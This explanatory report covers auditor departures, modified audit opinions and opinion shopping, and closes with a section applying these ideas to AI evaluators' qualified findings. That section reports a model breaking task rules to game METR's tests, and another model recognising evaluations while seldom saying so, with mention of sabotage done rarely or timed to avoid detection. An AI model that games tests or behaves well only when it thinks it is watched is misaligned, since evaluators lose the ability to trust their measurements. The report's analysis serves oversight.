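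According to the same working paper, Griffin and Lont (2010) found that share prices fell especially far after auditors resigned from companies with past securities lawsuits or a high risk of bankruptcy. The larger falls don't necessarily mean that those resignations were stronger evidence, because the same likelihood ratio can raise the estimated probability of a problem by many more percentage points at a company that investors already distrusted.

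All these studies look at a few days around the announcement, which may be too short. Choi, Mande and Son (2019), in *How do investors react to auditor resignations?*, used a longer window and found that prices start falling 60 days before a resignation becomes public and keep falling for at least 30 days after it, so the announcement-day reaction is only part of the decline. But much of the earlier decline may have nothing to do with the auditor. Poor sales, for example, can both lower a company's share price and lead its auditor to resign. Abnormal returns are also harder to measure over long windows. An error of 0.05% in a share's expected daily return adds up to 0.15% over three days but 4.5% over 90.

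Choi and colleagues also found that disclosed reportable events lowered prices in the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened American accounting rules. They took this as a sign that investors had stopped assuming every resignation was bad news and had begun to use the reasons given.

Individuals may draw fewer distinctions between auditor departures. In *Does information about auditor switches affect investing decisions?*, Schneider (2015) asked people to rate a company's risk and divide $10,000 between its shares and a money market account. The questionnaire had five versions, which differed in whether the company had changed auditors and why. A change raised the perceived risk and slightly reduced the amount invested. Whether the auditor had resigned or was dismissed made no significant difference, and disclosing a disagreement had no effect.

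### What the text and the timing predict

Share prices reflect what investors believed, which may have been wrong. A harder test is whether the company later had to restate its accounts, or correct figures it had already published. Burks and Stevens applied this test to about 1,400 auditor dismissals, as Roddel (2021) reports in *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*. Companies' disclosures of disagreements and other auditor concerns did not systematically predict restatements. Burks says this is because companies disclose such concerns too rarely and inconsistently, even though the rules require it.

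The date of the dismissal did help predict restatements. Companies almost always engage their auditor early in the financial year, so a company that dismisses its auditor in the second half has changed its mind within months. A later restatement was roughly 40% more likely after a dismissal in the third or fourth quarter, or during the audit work after year-end. Yet companies were no more likely to disclose a dispute when the dismissal was late.

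If 10% of companies that dismissed their auditor early went on to restate, a 40% increase would mean that about 14% of those that dismissed theirs late did. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise a 10% probability by roughly the same amount. Most late dismissals would still not be followed by a restatement. Roddel (2017), in *Investors*, reported larger figures from an earlier draft of the study, in which a late dismissal doubled the odds of a restatement and quadrupled the odds of a material weakness in internal control. Doubling the odds would raise a 10% restatement rate to about 18%. The later, smaller figure is safer to use.

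These findings seem to clash with those of Whisenant and colleagues, who found that disclosed concerns moved prices. This is partly because the studies measured different things, and investors can mark a company down for reasons that never lead to a restatement. Burks and Stevens also looked only at dismissals, where the company has the most control over how the departure is explained. Restatements are an imperfect measure of trouble too, since many correct innocent mistakes and undetected errors never lead to one.

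The main practical lesson is that a notice disclosing no dispute should barely reassure anyone, because companies disclose so few of them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies that dismiss their auditor will later restate their accounts, and that 8 of those 100 disclose a dispute, compared with 45 of the other 900. A disclosed dispute then raises the chance of a restatement from 10% to 15%, while the absence of one lowers it only to 9.7%.

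*Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk*, which covers resignations as well as dismissals, supports the emphasis on dates. Companies whose auditor left abruptly were more likely to have weak internal controls and to lose their stock-exchange listing in the following year. Their later operating performance was also worse. The departure date is worth checking first because it is public and hard to disguise.

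Signals can also reinforce each other. The 2018 working paper scored companies for signs of manipulated accounts and for bankruptcy risk, using data from the year before the auditor change. Bankruptcy risk was higher where the company both reported a resignation and had no successor to name, but neither fact alone was linked to higher risk. The link with signs of manipulation also came from the cases where both were present. These scores are statistical warnings, and a high score does not prove that anyone falsified anything.

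### Other reasons auditors leave

Fear of lawsuits is the main rival explanation. When a company collapses, its shareholders may sue the auditor even if the audit was sound. The working paper cites several studies that link resignations to litigation and bankruptcy risk. An auditor may therefore leave a company with accurate accounts but terrible prospects. Its exit is then much stronger evidence that the company may fail than that the managers are lying.

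An auditor short of staff may also drop small clients whose fees no longer cover the work. Fees offer a partial check on such explanations. *Audit fees around dismissals and resignations* (Griffin and Lont, 2011) reports unusually high fees both before and after a resignation, and unusually low ones around a dismissal. Griffin and Lont suggest that auditors and their successors cut prices to keep or win a client that might go elsewhere. A cheaper successor makes it more believable that the client switched to save money. If the old auditor's fees had jumped and the new one charges just as much, the client was probably hard or risky to audit.

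Auditors sometimes resign after bad news that is already public. *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations* estimates that a restatement greatly increases the odds that the auditor will resign, particularly if it involves fraud or turns a profit into a loss. A reader who has already allowed for the restatement should not treat the resignation as independent evidence. If, after a restatement, auditors leave 40% of dishonest companies and 30% of honest ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so the resignation adds only weak evidence of dishonesty.

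The labels "resignation" and "dismissal" are unreliable. A company that expects its auditor to resign can dismiss it first, and the filing will truthfully record a dismissal. An auditor can give months of notice so that the client has time to find a replacement, and this much calmer departure is recorded as a resignation. Both labels can cover the same kind of company. Lee found in *Auditor Changes and Stock Price Crashes* that the four largest audit firms tend to resign from clients at high risk of a share-price crash, and that such clients are also more likely to dismiss one of those firms than a smaller one.

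Mislabelling carries over into the research because, as Audit Analytics' *Understanding the Auditor Changes database* explains, the standard database takes its labels from the filings. Suppose auditors force 30 of 100 exits, but companies report 15 of those as dismissals. If a forced exit lowers the share price by 3% and any other exit has no effect, the 85 reported dismissals will show an average fall of about 0.5%. Dismissals in general would then appear to lower share prices slightly, although the whole effect came from the 15 mislabelled exits.

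Regulators can learn more about an auditor's departure by asking questions than from standard forms. Roddel (2021) describes a 2010 case in which the SEC asked a company called Blue Wave Group why it had dismissed its auditor. The company replied that the auditor had misrepresented its own expertise and assigned a student as the main contact. Burks suggests that regulators should ask such questions routinely.

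### Ernst & Young and Super Micro

Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, lost its stock-exchange listing after an accounting scandal in 2018, and in 2020 it paid $17.5 million to settle an SEC investigation without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Capital Brief. Ernst & Young (EY), one of the four largest audit firms, became its auditor in March 2023.

In July 2024, during its first audit of the company, EY raised concerns about governance, transparency and internal control. In August, Hindenburg Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), publicly alleged accounting improprieties. The board set up a special committee to investigate. Fortune (2024) reported that its only member had joined the board that month to lead the inquiry. EY received the committee's interim findings on 2 October, according to the financial news site TipRanks.

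EY resigned on 24 October without having issued any audit report, according to a summary of the filing on the trading platform Moomoo. Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* quotes EY's letter, in which EY wrote that it could no longer rely on what managers and the board's audit committee told it and was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". Newsday reported that EY had also questioned the company's commitment to integrity and the board's independence from the chief executive.

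Super Micro published its notice on Wednesday 30 October, the last day the rules allowed. The company said it disagreed with EY's decision and did not expect to restate its accounts. EY agreed with only parts of the filing, according to the financial site Longport. ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits* reports that the shares fell 33% that day.

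The 33% fall in Super Micro's shares was more than ten times the average fall in Lynch's figures for resignations without a successor. Nearly every warning sign was present. EY had resigned in the middle of an audit, with no replacement named, and its specific reason concerned the honesty of the people supplying the evidence. Most of these signs follow from EY's single decision, though, so they are not independent evidence. Investors also had a reason to sell besides suspicion of fraud. Super Micro was already late with its annual report and could not file one without an auditor, which put its Nasdaq listing at risk. If investors thought that proven fraud would destroy 80% of the company's value, and nothing else had mattered, a 33% fall would mean that they considered fraud about 40 percentage points more likely than the day before. The listing risk must account for some of the fall, so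 the increase implied by this calculation is too high.

On 18 November the company hired another large audit firm, BDO (Gerut, *Super Micro just hired a new auditor*, 2024). On 2 December it announced the special committee's conclusions. The committee had found no evidence of misconduct by managers or the board, and judged that the audit committee had acted independently. It also concluded that the facts it had examined did not support EY's resignation or the reasons EY gave. It nevertheless recommended a new chief financial officer and a new chief compliance officer, according to Fortune (2024). The shares rose by more than 20% that morning, according to ABC News' *Super Micro's shares jump after server maker says review finds no evidence*.

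The inquiry, which had help from outside lawyers and forensic accountants, covered more than nine million documents and 68 interviews, Tech Monitor reported. It examined the rehiring of employees who had left after the 2018 scandal, how the company recorded sales, export controls, and dealings with related parties, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. But EY had doubted whether the board was independent of management, and the board had chosen the person who cleared it, so the inquiry could not settle that doubt. Analysts at JPMorgan told clients to watch whether BDO would accept the committee's findings or investigate for itself, NBC New York reported.

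When the committee reported, EY's successor, BDO, had not yet certified any of the company's filings or spoken publicly about the governance questions, according to NBC New York. An unmodified opinion from BDO would weaken the suspicion that the published figures were badly wrong, but it would not show that EY was wrong to leave, because EY had said that it could not trust the people it depended on for evidence.

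## Using the evidence on qualified opinions and going-concern warnings

EY resigned as Super Micro's auditor, but an auditor that doubts its client's accounts can instead finish the audit and state its reservations in the report. Auditors choose among the four opinions by a published procedure, so a reader who knows the procedure can use the opinion to infer what the auditor concluded.

### How an auditor chooses an opinion

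The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes audit rules that many countries outside the United States use. Its *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* requires an auditor with a reservation to decide whether it has found an error or could not get the evidence it needed. The auditor then decides whether the effect on the accounts is material or, where evidence is missing, could be, and if so, whether the effect is also "pervasive".

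| | Not material | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain an error | Unmodified opinion | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Unmodified opinion | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An effect is pervasive if it spreads beyond particular items in the accounts, if the few items it affects make up a large part of the accounts, or if it concerns a disclosure that is essential to understanding the accounts. Northmoor's missing leases come to $15 million against assets of $200 million and affect only a few lines, so the auditor qualifies its opinion. The uncounted stock is a single item, but at $60 million it makes up 30% of the assets, so the auditor disclaims an opinion.

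A single error can also be pervasive. In the IAASB's model adverse opinion, a group has left a newly acquired subsidiary out of its combined accounts, which makes many of the figures wrong.

The PCAOB reaches much the same results for American companies without a table. It tells auditors to consider the size of an error in dollars, how much the item matters to the company, how many figures the error affects and how it affects the accounts as a whole. Neither body sets a percentage, so two careful auditors could classify the same problem differently.

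Not every gap in the work counts as missing evidence. If the auditor misses Northmoor's stock count but can establish the quantities some other way, there is no scope limitation. There is also none if Northmoor hires the auditor to report only on its balance sheet and gives the auditor full access to the underlying records.

Uncertainty about the future is a separate case. If a customer is suing Northmoor, nobody can have conclusive evidence of the outcome yet. The managers have to estimate the likely cost or explain why they can't, and the auditor can give an unmodified opinion if the available evidence supports the managers' analysis. But if Northmoor's lawyers wrote a memo on the case and the managers won't hand it over, the auditor has a scope limitation, because the evidence exists.

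Once an auditor has given an adverse opinion or disclaimed an opinion, both sets of rules bar it from giving favourable opinions on individual items in the accounts, because these would undercut the main message. The PCAOB also tells an auditor that disclaims not to list the procedures it carried out. The auditor must still disclose any other faults it knows about.

### When managers block the evidence

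Suppose Northmoor's managers forbid the auditor to write to customers and confirm what they owe. The IAASB sets out what the auditor must do if the restriction looks likely to lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer:

1. It asks the managers to lift the restriction.
2. If they refuse, it tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence, such as checking whether the customers later paid.
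3. If it finds none, and the possible errors could be material but not pervasive, it qualifies its opinion.
4. If the possible errors could be pervasive, it withdraws from the audit where the law allows and where this is practicable. Otherwise, it disclaims.

Before withdrawing, the auditor must tell the board about any errors it has found that would have led it to modify its opinion. It may also have a legal or professional duty to explain its withdrawal to regulators or shareholders. An auditor that has almost finished can complete as much of the audit as possible, publish a disclaimer that explains the obstruction, and then withdraw. Some laws forbid auditors, particularly auditors of public bodies, to withdraw early.

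Under the American rule, an auditor ordinarily disclaims an opinion when the client significantly restricts the audit. The public then gets a report that includes the reasons, whereas an auditor that withdraws under the international rule may leave no report. An auditor that left mid-audit might therefore have otherwise issued a disclaimer, and the lack of a critical report doesn't mean its concerns were milder.

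The IAASB also says that obstruction can affect the auditor's view of the risk of fraud. If managers stop an auditor from contacting customers, the auditor loses the evidence those customers could have provided and also has a reason to trust the rest of the evidence less.

### Why qualified opinions are rare among American listed companies

An auditor that expects to modify its opinion has to show the board the proposed wording and explain the reasons. The board can then dispute the facts or supply more evidence. In the United States, a listed company also has a strong incentive to fix the problem at this point.

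The SEC normally refuses to accept accounts if the auditor has given a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer. Its staff call this a "substantial deficiency" and treat the annual report as late. The company can then lose access to a short form for selling new securities and to the form for issuing shares to employees. Waivers are rare, and a company must get one before it files.

According to the SEC's *Codification of Staff Accounting Bulletins*, an opinion qualified for missing evidence is unacceptable because the auditor could not perform all the procedures that professional standards require. An opinion qualified for an accounting error is also unacceptable, because the SEC presumes that the accounts are inaccurate or misleading even if a footnote or the auditor's report explains the error. As early as 1970, the SEC issued *Accounting Series Release No. 115* in response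 to companies whose auditors had qualified their opinions on matters so important that the SEC doubted the reports met its rules.

If Northmoor's managers refuse to add the leases, their annual report will therefore be rejected, so they will probably give in. If they do, the auditor will issue an unmodified opinion, and investors will learn of the dispute only if the auditor leaves soon enough that the company must mention it in the exit notice.

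This makes published opinions a poor guide to how often auditors object. Suppose auditors find material errors in the draft accounts of 100 out of 1,000 companies, and 97 of those companies correct them. The auditors objected to 10% of the draft accounts, but the public sees only three modified opinions and might put the rate at 0.3%.

Lenders can add to the pressure. Audit Analytics cites Valeant Pharmaceuticals, a drug company that missed a filing deadline in 2016 and could have defaulted on substantial loans if its auditor had given anything other than a clean opinion.

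A qualified opinion matters in these cases because the SEC will reject the accounts or a bank can demand its money back. METR could say publicly that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report was inadequate, but it had no power to reject the report and require better evidence.

Going-concern warnings are the exception, because the SEC accepts an otherwise clean report with one, provided the auditor uses the words "substantial doubt" and doesn't make its conclusion conditional. The company must prominently describe its financial difficulties and give a viable plan for surviving at least 12 months from the date of the accounts. Without one, it may have to prepare its accounts on the assumption that it will close. These warnings do reach the public, since correcting the accounts wouldn't remove the warning for a company that can't repay its loans.

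### How share prices respond to qualified opinions

Most of the older American studies were of "subject to" opinions, which auditors once gave when something important, such as a lawsuit, was unresolved. Auditors no longer give them, so the results do not apply exactly to today's qualified opinions.

*Market Reaction to Modified Audit Opinions* reports that Dodd and colleagues (1984) found no significant share-price reaction when auditors issued modified opinions. Chow and Rice (1982) reached the same result, while Loudder and colleagues (1992) found a fall. The full title of Dodd and colleagues' paper mentions two difficulties, announcement dates and concurrent disclosures. To run an event study, a researcher needs to know the day investors learned of the opinion. If Northmoor announces its results in February, tells analysts about the qualification in March and files its full report in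 April, a researcher who measures the price in April will probably find no reaction.

In *Audit Qualifications and Share Prices*, Shevlin and Whittred (1984) dealt with part of the second difficulty by separating companies whose profits beat expectations from those whose profits fell short. They found no substantive evidence that a qualification moved share prices in the month it was announced. But companies with certain kinds of qualification had already lost value over the previous year. Investors apparently learned of the trouble from other sources before the auditor reported.

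In 1986, Dopuch, Holthausen and Leftwich found that shares fell when the *Wall Street Journal* reported a "subject to" opinion, which is surprising if investors could already read the opinion in the company's filing. Letourneau, in *Evidence on whether media disclosure of "subject to" audit opinions*, repeated the test on later data and found no such effect.

These results give little reason to think investors learned much on the day a qualified opinion came out. They don't show that auditors' objections were unimportant, because the data exclude objections that led companies to correct their accounts. The SEC also rejects most serious qualifications, so the ones researchers could study in American filings were largely those it would accept.

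### How share prices respond to going-concern warnings

The early results looked stronger for going-concern warnings. *Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports* (Menon and Williams, 2010) used a much larger sample than earlier studies and found negative abnormal returns when companies disclosed a warning. Prices fell further when the auditor cited trouble obtaining financing.

But a company that receives a warning usually has other bad news. Kaplan, Mowchan and Weisbrod (2014), in *Does Institutional Investor Behavior Influence the Market Reaction*, tried to account for this by matching companies with a first warning to similarly distressed companies without one. The warned companies had additional negative returns and heavier trading when they filed their annual reports. The effect was larger where big investors had sold more of the shares during the year.

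Myers, Shipman and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the market response to going concern modifications*, found that most companies disclose the going-concern warning at the same time as their annual results. A troubled company's results may include a broken loan agreement or a large write-down as well as a loss, so a fall in its share price that day reflects this news as well as the warning. The researchers therefore compared companies that published both together with companies that published their results first and the warning later.

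In a hypothetical version of the test, the first group's shares fall 12% on the day the results and the warning come out together. The second group's shares fall 10% on their results and another 1% when the warning follows a few weeks later. The warning seems to account for 1 or 2 percentage points, but a researcher who looked only at the first group would have attributed all 12 to it.

Myers and colleagues found that the additional response to the warning was statistically weak and much smaller than earlier research had suggested. This held when they limited the sample to first-time warnings, as Menon and Williams had done. Investors also appeared to learn more about bankruptcy risk from what managers disclosed with the results than from the presence of a warning.

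Their comparison is more convincing than matching because all the companies in it received a warning. One weakness is that companies choose when to announce their results, and troubled ones tend to wait. Among newly warned companies that changed their timing from the previous year, 86% switched from publishing results before the audit report to publishing both together. Still, the two groups had similar earnings surprises and rates of later bankruptcy.

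The small reaction may also understate what auditors contribute. Managers have to disclose going-concern problems, and an auditor who is about to issue a warning can insist that they do. Investors then learn of the problem from the managers, and the share price falls before the auditor's warning appears or at the same time. Researchers running an event study would attribute very little of that fall to the auditor.

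### What the warnings predict

Most companies that receive a going-concern warning do not go bankrupt soon afterwards. In the sample that Myers and colleagues used for matching, about 9% of warned companies went bankrupt. In some other American samples, about one company in six went bankrupt within a year of its first warning.

Auditors also miss many failures. This can happen even when unwarned companies rarely fail, because there are so many of them. In a hypothetical market, 9% of 1,000 warned companies and 0.5% of 18,000 unwarned companies go bankrupt. Each group has 90 bankruptcies, so half of all the failures come without a warning. Older American research found a share close to half.

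A warning in this market is nevertheless strong evidence. Auditors warned 50% of the companies that failed and about 4.8% of those that survived, a likelihood ratio of about 10. With a warning, the probability of bankruptcy rises from just under 1% to 9%. Neither the 91% of warned companies that survived nor the half of failures that auditors missed makes the warnings useless, because bankruptcy was rare to begin with.

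An auditor who issues a going-concern warning is reporting substantial doubt about the company's survival, not predicting bankruptcy, so the warning is not necessarily a mistake if the company survives. Managers may also respond to the warning by selling a factory or raising money, and the company may survive partly because of it.

### Whether a warning causes the failure

A going-concern warning could also harm the company. A bank that reads it may refuse to renew a loan, and suppliers may demand cash in advance. Menon and Williams found that share prices fell more when a warning triggered a technical violation of the company's debt terms or cited trouble getting finance. This fits the idea that warnings do damage, but these companies were probably in more danger to start with.

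One way to test the idea is to compare warned companies with unwarned ones in similar financial condition. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* (2022) examines with this design whether the effect grew during the American corporate governance crisis of 2002 and the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

It is hard to find unwarned companies that are similar to the warned ones. When Myers and colleagues matched companies on profitability, debt and measures of distress, about 9% of the warned companies went bankrupt, compared with 0.5% of the others. If the groups were truly alike, this would mean that warnings multiplied the risk of bankruptcy by 18. Myers and colleagues instead concluded that the match was poor, because it left out things that auditors know about and use in deciding whether to issue a warning, such as broken loan agreements, problems with suppliers and managers'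 plans for a rescue.

By the same figures, warnings could have pushed at most 9 in 100 of the warned companies into bankruptcy, even if they had caused every bankruptcy in that group. The true number must be lower, since some of those companies would have failed anyway.

A better test would compare equally troubled companies whose auditors differ in how readily they give warnings. Suppose strict auditors warn 40 of every 100 such clients and lenient auditors warn 20. If 10 of the strict auditors' clients fail and 9 of the lenient auditors' clients do, the 20 extra warnings have led to one extra failure, so a warning would raise the chance of failure by about 5 percentage points. But companies choose their auditors, and the most troubled ones may look for a lenient one, which would leave strict auditors with healthier clients.

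### How Lennox measured opinion shopping

Researchers used to look for opinion shopping by comparing the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. Krishnan (1994) and others found that the new auditor's opinion was not generally more favourable, and concluded that shopping did not work in the United States. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, argued that the new auditor's opinion should instead be compared with the one the company would have received that same year if it had kept its old auditor.

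Nobody can observe that opinion, so Lennox estimated it. Using data on British companies that changed auditors and others that did not, he modelled how the chance of an unfavourable opinion depended on a company's circumstances and on whether it switched. He could then calculate each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and if it changed. If companies tend to choose the option with the lower chance, they are behaving as opinion shoppers would.

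An invented example shows why the older test can fail. Of 100 companies that switched auditors, 30 had received an unfavourable opinion from their old auditor the year before, and 45 receive one from the new auditor. Their finances have deteriorated over that year, and the model predicts that 60 would have received an unfavourable opinion if they had stayed, so switching has spared 15 of them even though the number of unfavourable opinions rose. The method can also detect opinion shopping by companies that keep a lenient auditor when a new one would be stricter.

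Lennox found that the predicted advantage of switching was a highly significant predictor of auditor changes in Britain. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) then applied the method to American auditor dismissals from 1996 to 1998. American companies had to disclose much more when they changed auditors, which should have discouraged opinion shopping, but Lennox still estimated that shopping motivated 17% of dismissals.

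These dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than others. A company that waits can better judge what its present auditor will say, and it leaves the new auditor less time to find problems. It may also need longer to find a compliant firm. Any of these could help explain why late dismissals predicted restatements in the research by Burks and Stevens.

Lennox also checked whether the company's exit notice mentioned approval by the board's audit committee. Committees were less likely to approve dismissals that his model linked to opinion shopping, and independent members were more likely to leave committees that had disapproved. These members may have resigned in protest, or managers may have removed them. The notices do not distinguish committees that objected from those that took no part in the decision, so Lennox had to estimate the difference statistically.

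The 17% figure is a useful starting point for reading a dismissal. If 60% of shopping dismissals and 30% of the others come late in the year, then of 100 dismissals, about 10 are late and motivated by shopping, and about 25 are late but made for other reasons. A late dismissal would then have roughly a 29% chance of being opinion shopping. However, the estimate depends on how well the model predicts opinions, and the poor match that Myers and colleagues found between warned and unwarned companies shows that auditors know a lot that standard financial data leave out.

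### Where shopping succeeds

Later studies mostly agree that opinion shopping can work. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes research on more than 11,000 distressed American companies from 2004 to 2012, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had tightened the rules. Troubled companies could still find a new audit firm that was less likely to raise concerns, and opinion shopping was associated with lower audit quality and more reporting failures.

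*Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* applied Lennox's approach to auditors' opinions on internal controls. Companies succeeded in shopping for clean opinions, mainly where audit firms competed hard for clients. More choice of auditor may therefore make shopping easier, because it gives a company more chances to find a lenient one.

*Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain obtained better opinions by changing audit firms, but found no evidence that they did so by changing the partner in charge. It contrasts this with earlier evidence from China, where companies did obtain better opinions by changing partners. Checking only whether the audit firm has changed could therefore miss some opinion-shopping in China, though apparently not in Spain.

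A more favorable opinion after a switch can also be more accurate. Smith School of Business's *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes research on companies that received better going-concern opinions after moving between offices of the same audit firm. The researchers concluded that these companies were more interested in expertise than in hiding bad news, since they tended to move to larger offices with the relevant specialists.

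Ha found similarly mixed share-price reactions when companies with qualified opinions switched auditors. Abnormal returns were positive if a company's finances were improving and negative if they were deteriorating. Investors seem to have accepted the innocent explanation for the switch only when other evidence supported it.

### What critical audit matters add

Critical audit matters, the routine notes on especially hard judgements, are a milder signal than any of these. Under the PCAOB's definition, as given by Compliance Week, such a matter must also relate to something material in the accounts and be one that the auditor discussed, or should have discussed, with the audit committee. For Northmoor, it might be the value of old stock that the company may have to sell at a discount. The auditor would explain why this value was hard to judge and how it approached the judgement.

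Longer audit reports were meant to tell investors more than whether the accounts had passed. Using British evidence, *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?* (2022) found that they did not inform investors. One likely reason is that careful investors already know where the hard judgements are. A manufacturer's investors, for example, do not need an auditor to tell them that old stock is difficult to value.

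Routine wording makes the problem worse. Suppose auditors describe stock valuation as a critical audit matter at 80% of manufacturers with a serious accounting problem and 75% of those without one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.07, so a reader who put the chance of a problem at 10% should raise it to only about 10.6% after seeing the description. A matter that is new this year, or unusual in the industry, should be more informative, because auditors would be less likely to include it out of habit.

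Extra detail can even mislead. The IAASB generally bars auditors who disclaim an opinion from adding a section on key audit matters, its version of these notes. If an auditor said it could not give an opinion on Northmoor's accounts, several paragraphs about how carefully it had examined the company's tax bill would make that part look more reliable than it is.

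## Classifying an AI evaluator's qualified finding

AI evaluators don't have a standard set of opinions to choose from, as auditors do. They state their reservations in their own words, sometimes in a footnote or in a paragraph of the developer's launch document, so readers have to classify the findings themselves. Readers can sort most reports by asking five questions.

1. Which claim is the evaluator judging? An auditor always judges whether the accounts are fair. An AI report can cover what a model is able to do, how it tends to behave, whether the resulting risk is low, and whether the developer has shown that it is low. A reservation about one of these may leave the others untouched, so it helps to write them down separately.

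2. What is the reservation? The evaluator may think the claim is wrong, or may lack the evidence to judge it. The international audit rules provide for these two cases. AI reports often contain another, in which the evaluator accepts the claim but thinks the developer's argument fails to establish it.

3. What caused it? The model may have behaved in a way that spoiled the test. The test may have been too short or too artificial. Or the developer may have held back time, access or documents.

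4. Who could have removed the cause? The answer is often someone other than whoever caused the problem. If a model sees through an artificial test, the evaluator could build a better one, and the developer could give it the weeks it needs to do so.

5. What conclusion survives, and on whose evidence? Cross out every result that the reservation touches. If the evaluator still reaches a conclusion, something else must support it, and that may be the developer's own data.

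### When the measurement fails

In June 2026 METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. METR's main test estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

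GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of these tasks more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Runs that broke the rules | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
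| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. Three attempts succeed within the rules, three fail, and four break the rules. The success rate is 30% if those four count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 50% if the tester leaves them out. The model's time horizon is therefore below, above or exactly 16 hours, depending on the scoring.

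Counting the four as failures assumes the model could not have done any of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes assumes it could have done them all. Its ability when it keeps to the rules is probably somewhere in between, so someone who wants reassurance about its abilities should not rely on the lowest figure. Even that figure could be too high if some rule-breaking went undetected, because METR would have scored those runs as successes.

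Excluding the disputed runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. This helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three time-horizon figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

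METR could still draw its conclusion about risk because it used other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are weaker evidence than a successful test would have been. The scores came from the company whose model was under review. The trend can't show whether a new model has jumped ahead of it, and finding such models is one of the main reasons to test. The conclusion may well be right, since the model could have been much more capable than METR thought and still fallen short of full automation. But it is METR's judgement of evidence that others produced, so readers should give it less weight than one of METR's own measurements.

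The cause is harder to identify. The model broke the rules, but METR notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often that happens. The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that the test affected the model's behavior. OpenAI reports that in the institute's tests of hacking ability, the model attempted to cheat in 12% of runs, compared with 15% for the earlier GPT-5.5. OpenAI thinks its training may have contributed, because it had tried to make the model more persistent. METR might have reduced the problem by rewriting and rerunning tasks, and OpenAI by training the model differently.

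None of this is obstruction. OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model, access to the model's raw written reasoning and information about incidents inside the company, although OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text.

OpenAI then published its own summary of the finding in the model's system card, the document a developer issues with a new model to describe its tests and risks. The summary links to METR's report and states that METR did not consider the measurement robust. It omits all three time estimates, so someone who read only the system card would not learn that one way of counting gave more than 270 hours. It also attributes METR's risk judgement to evaluation results and incident reports that OpenAI had shared, whereas METR cited benchmark scores and the trend. This difference changes the answer to the fifth question, so the evaluator's own text is worth reading whenever there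 is one.

OpenAI first offered the model as a preview, and OpenAI promised a larger set of evaluation results once it became broadly available.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. If it does, its good behaviour in the test is very weak evidence of how it will behave outside the test.

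Suppose that, if it believed a set of tests was real, a dangerously misaligned model would misbehave at least once 80% of the time, and a sound model never would. A reader who puts the chance of dangerous misalignment at 10% should lower it to about 2% after a clean result. But if the misaligned model recognises the tests nine times out of ten and behaves well whenever it does, the tests catch it only 8% of the time. A clean result is then very weak evidence of safety, and should lower the reader's estimate only from 10% to 9.3%.

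Anthropic gave Apollo Research two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, on 24 and 26 January 2026, before releasing the model in February. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often stated that it might be in a test. Apollo decided that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a summary that Apollo co-wrote for the model's system card, Anthropic reports that Apollo's work "should not provide evidence for or against" the model's alignment.

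That sentence answers the fifth question unusually well. No conclusion remains, and the remark about finding no egregious misalignment does not count as a mildly favourable conclusion.

The finding was qualified because the model recognised the tests, which was partly a flaw in the tests, and there was little time to build better ones. Anthropic controlled the launch date and could have allowed more time, so it would help to know whether Apollo asked for it. If Apollo asked and Anthropic refused, the qualification would also reflect a restriction imposed by the developer, which is more worrying than a scientific problem alone.

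The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of the same model for three working days and published a qualified finding. It saw no sabotage of AI safety research, but warned that evaluation awareness complicated the result, that it had tried only a few scenarios, and that a model might sabotage work very rarely or wait until it was confident of not being caught. Apollo, another competent evaluator, responded to a similar difficulty by declining to assess the model. No standard specifies how much evaluation awareness should stop an evaluator from drawing a conclusion.

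It is also difficult to measure awareness. The easiest method is to count how often a model mentions being tested, but the Institute's results, as Anthropic reproduces them, show why the count can mislead:

| Institute's measure of awareness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Correctly picked which of two conversations was a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
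| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests far less often than the older models but was better at spotting them. Anthropic reached a similar view from its own work, writing that the model "is not consistently forthright about this awareness". The 2.3% also contrasts with the high levels that Apollo saw. The two organisations used different tests, and perhaps different versions of the model, so a rate of awareness applies only to the model and test it was measured on.

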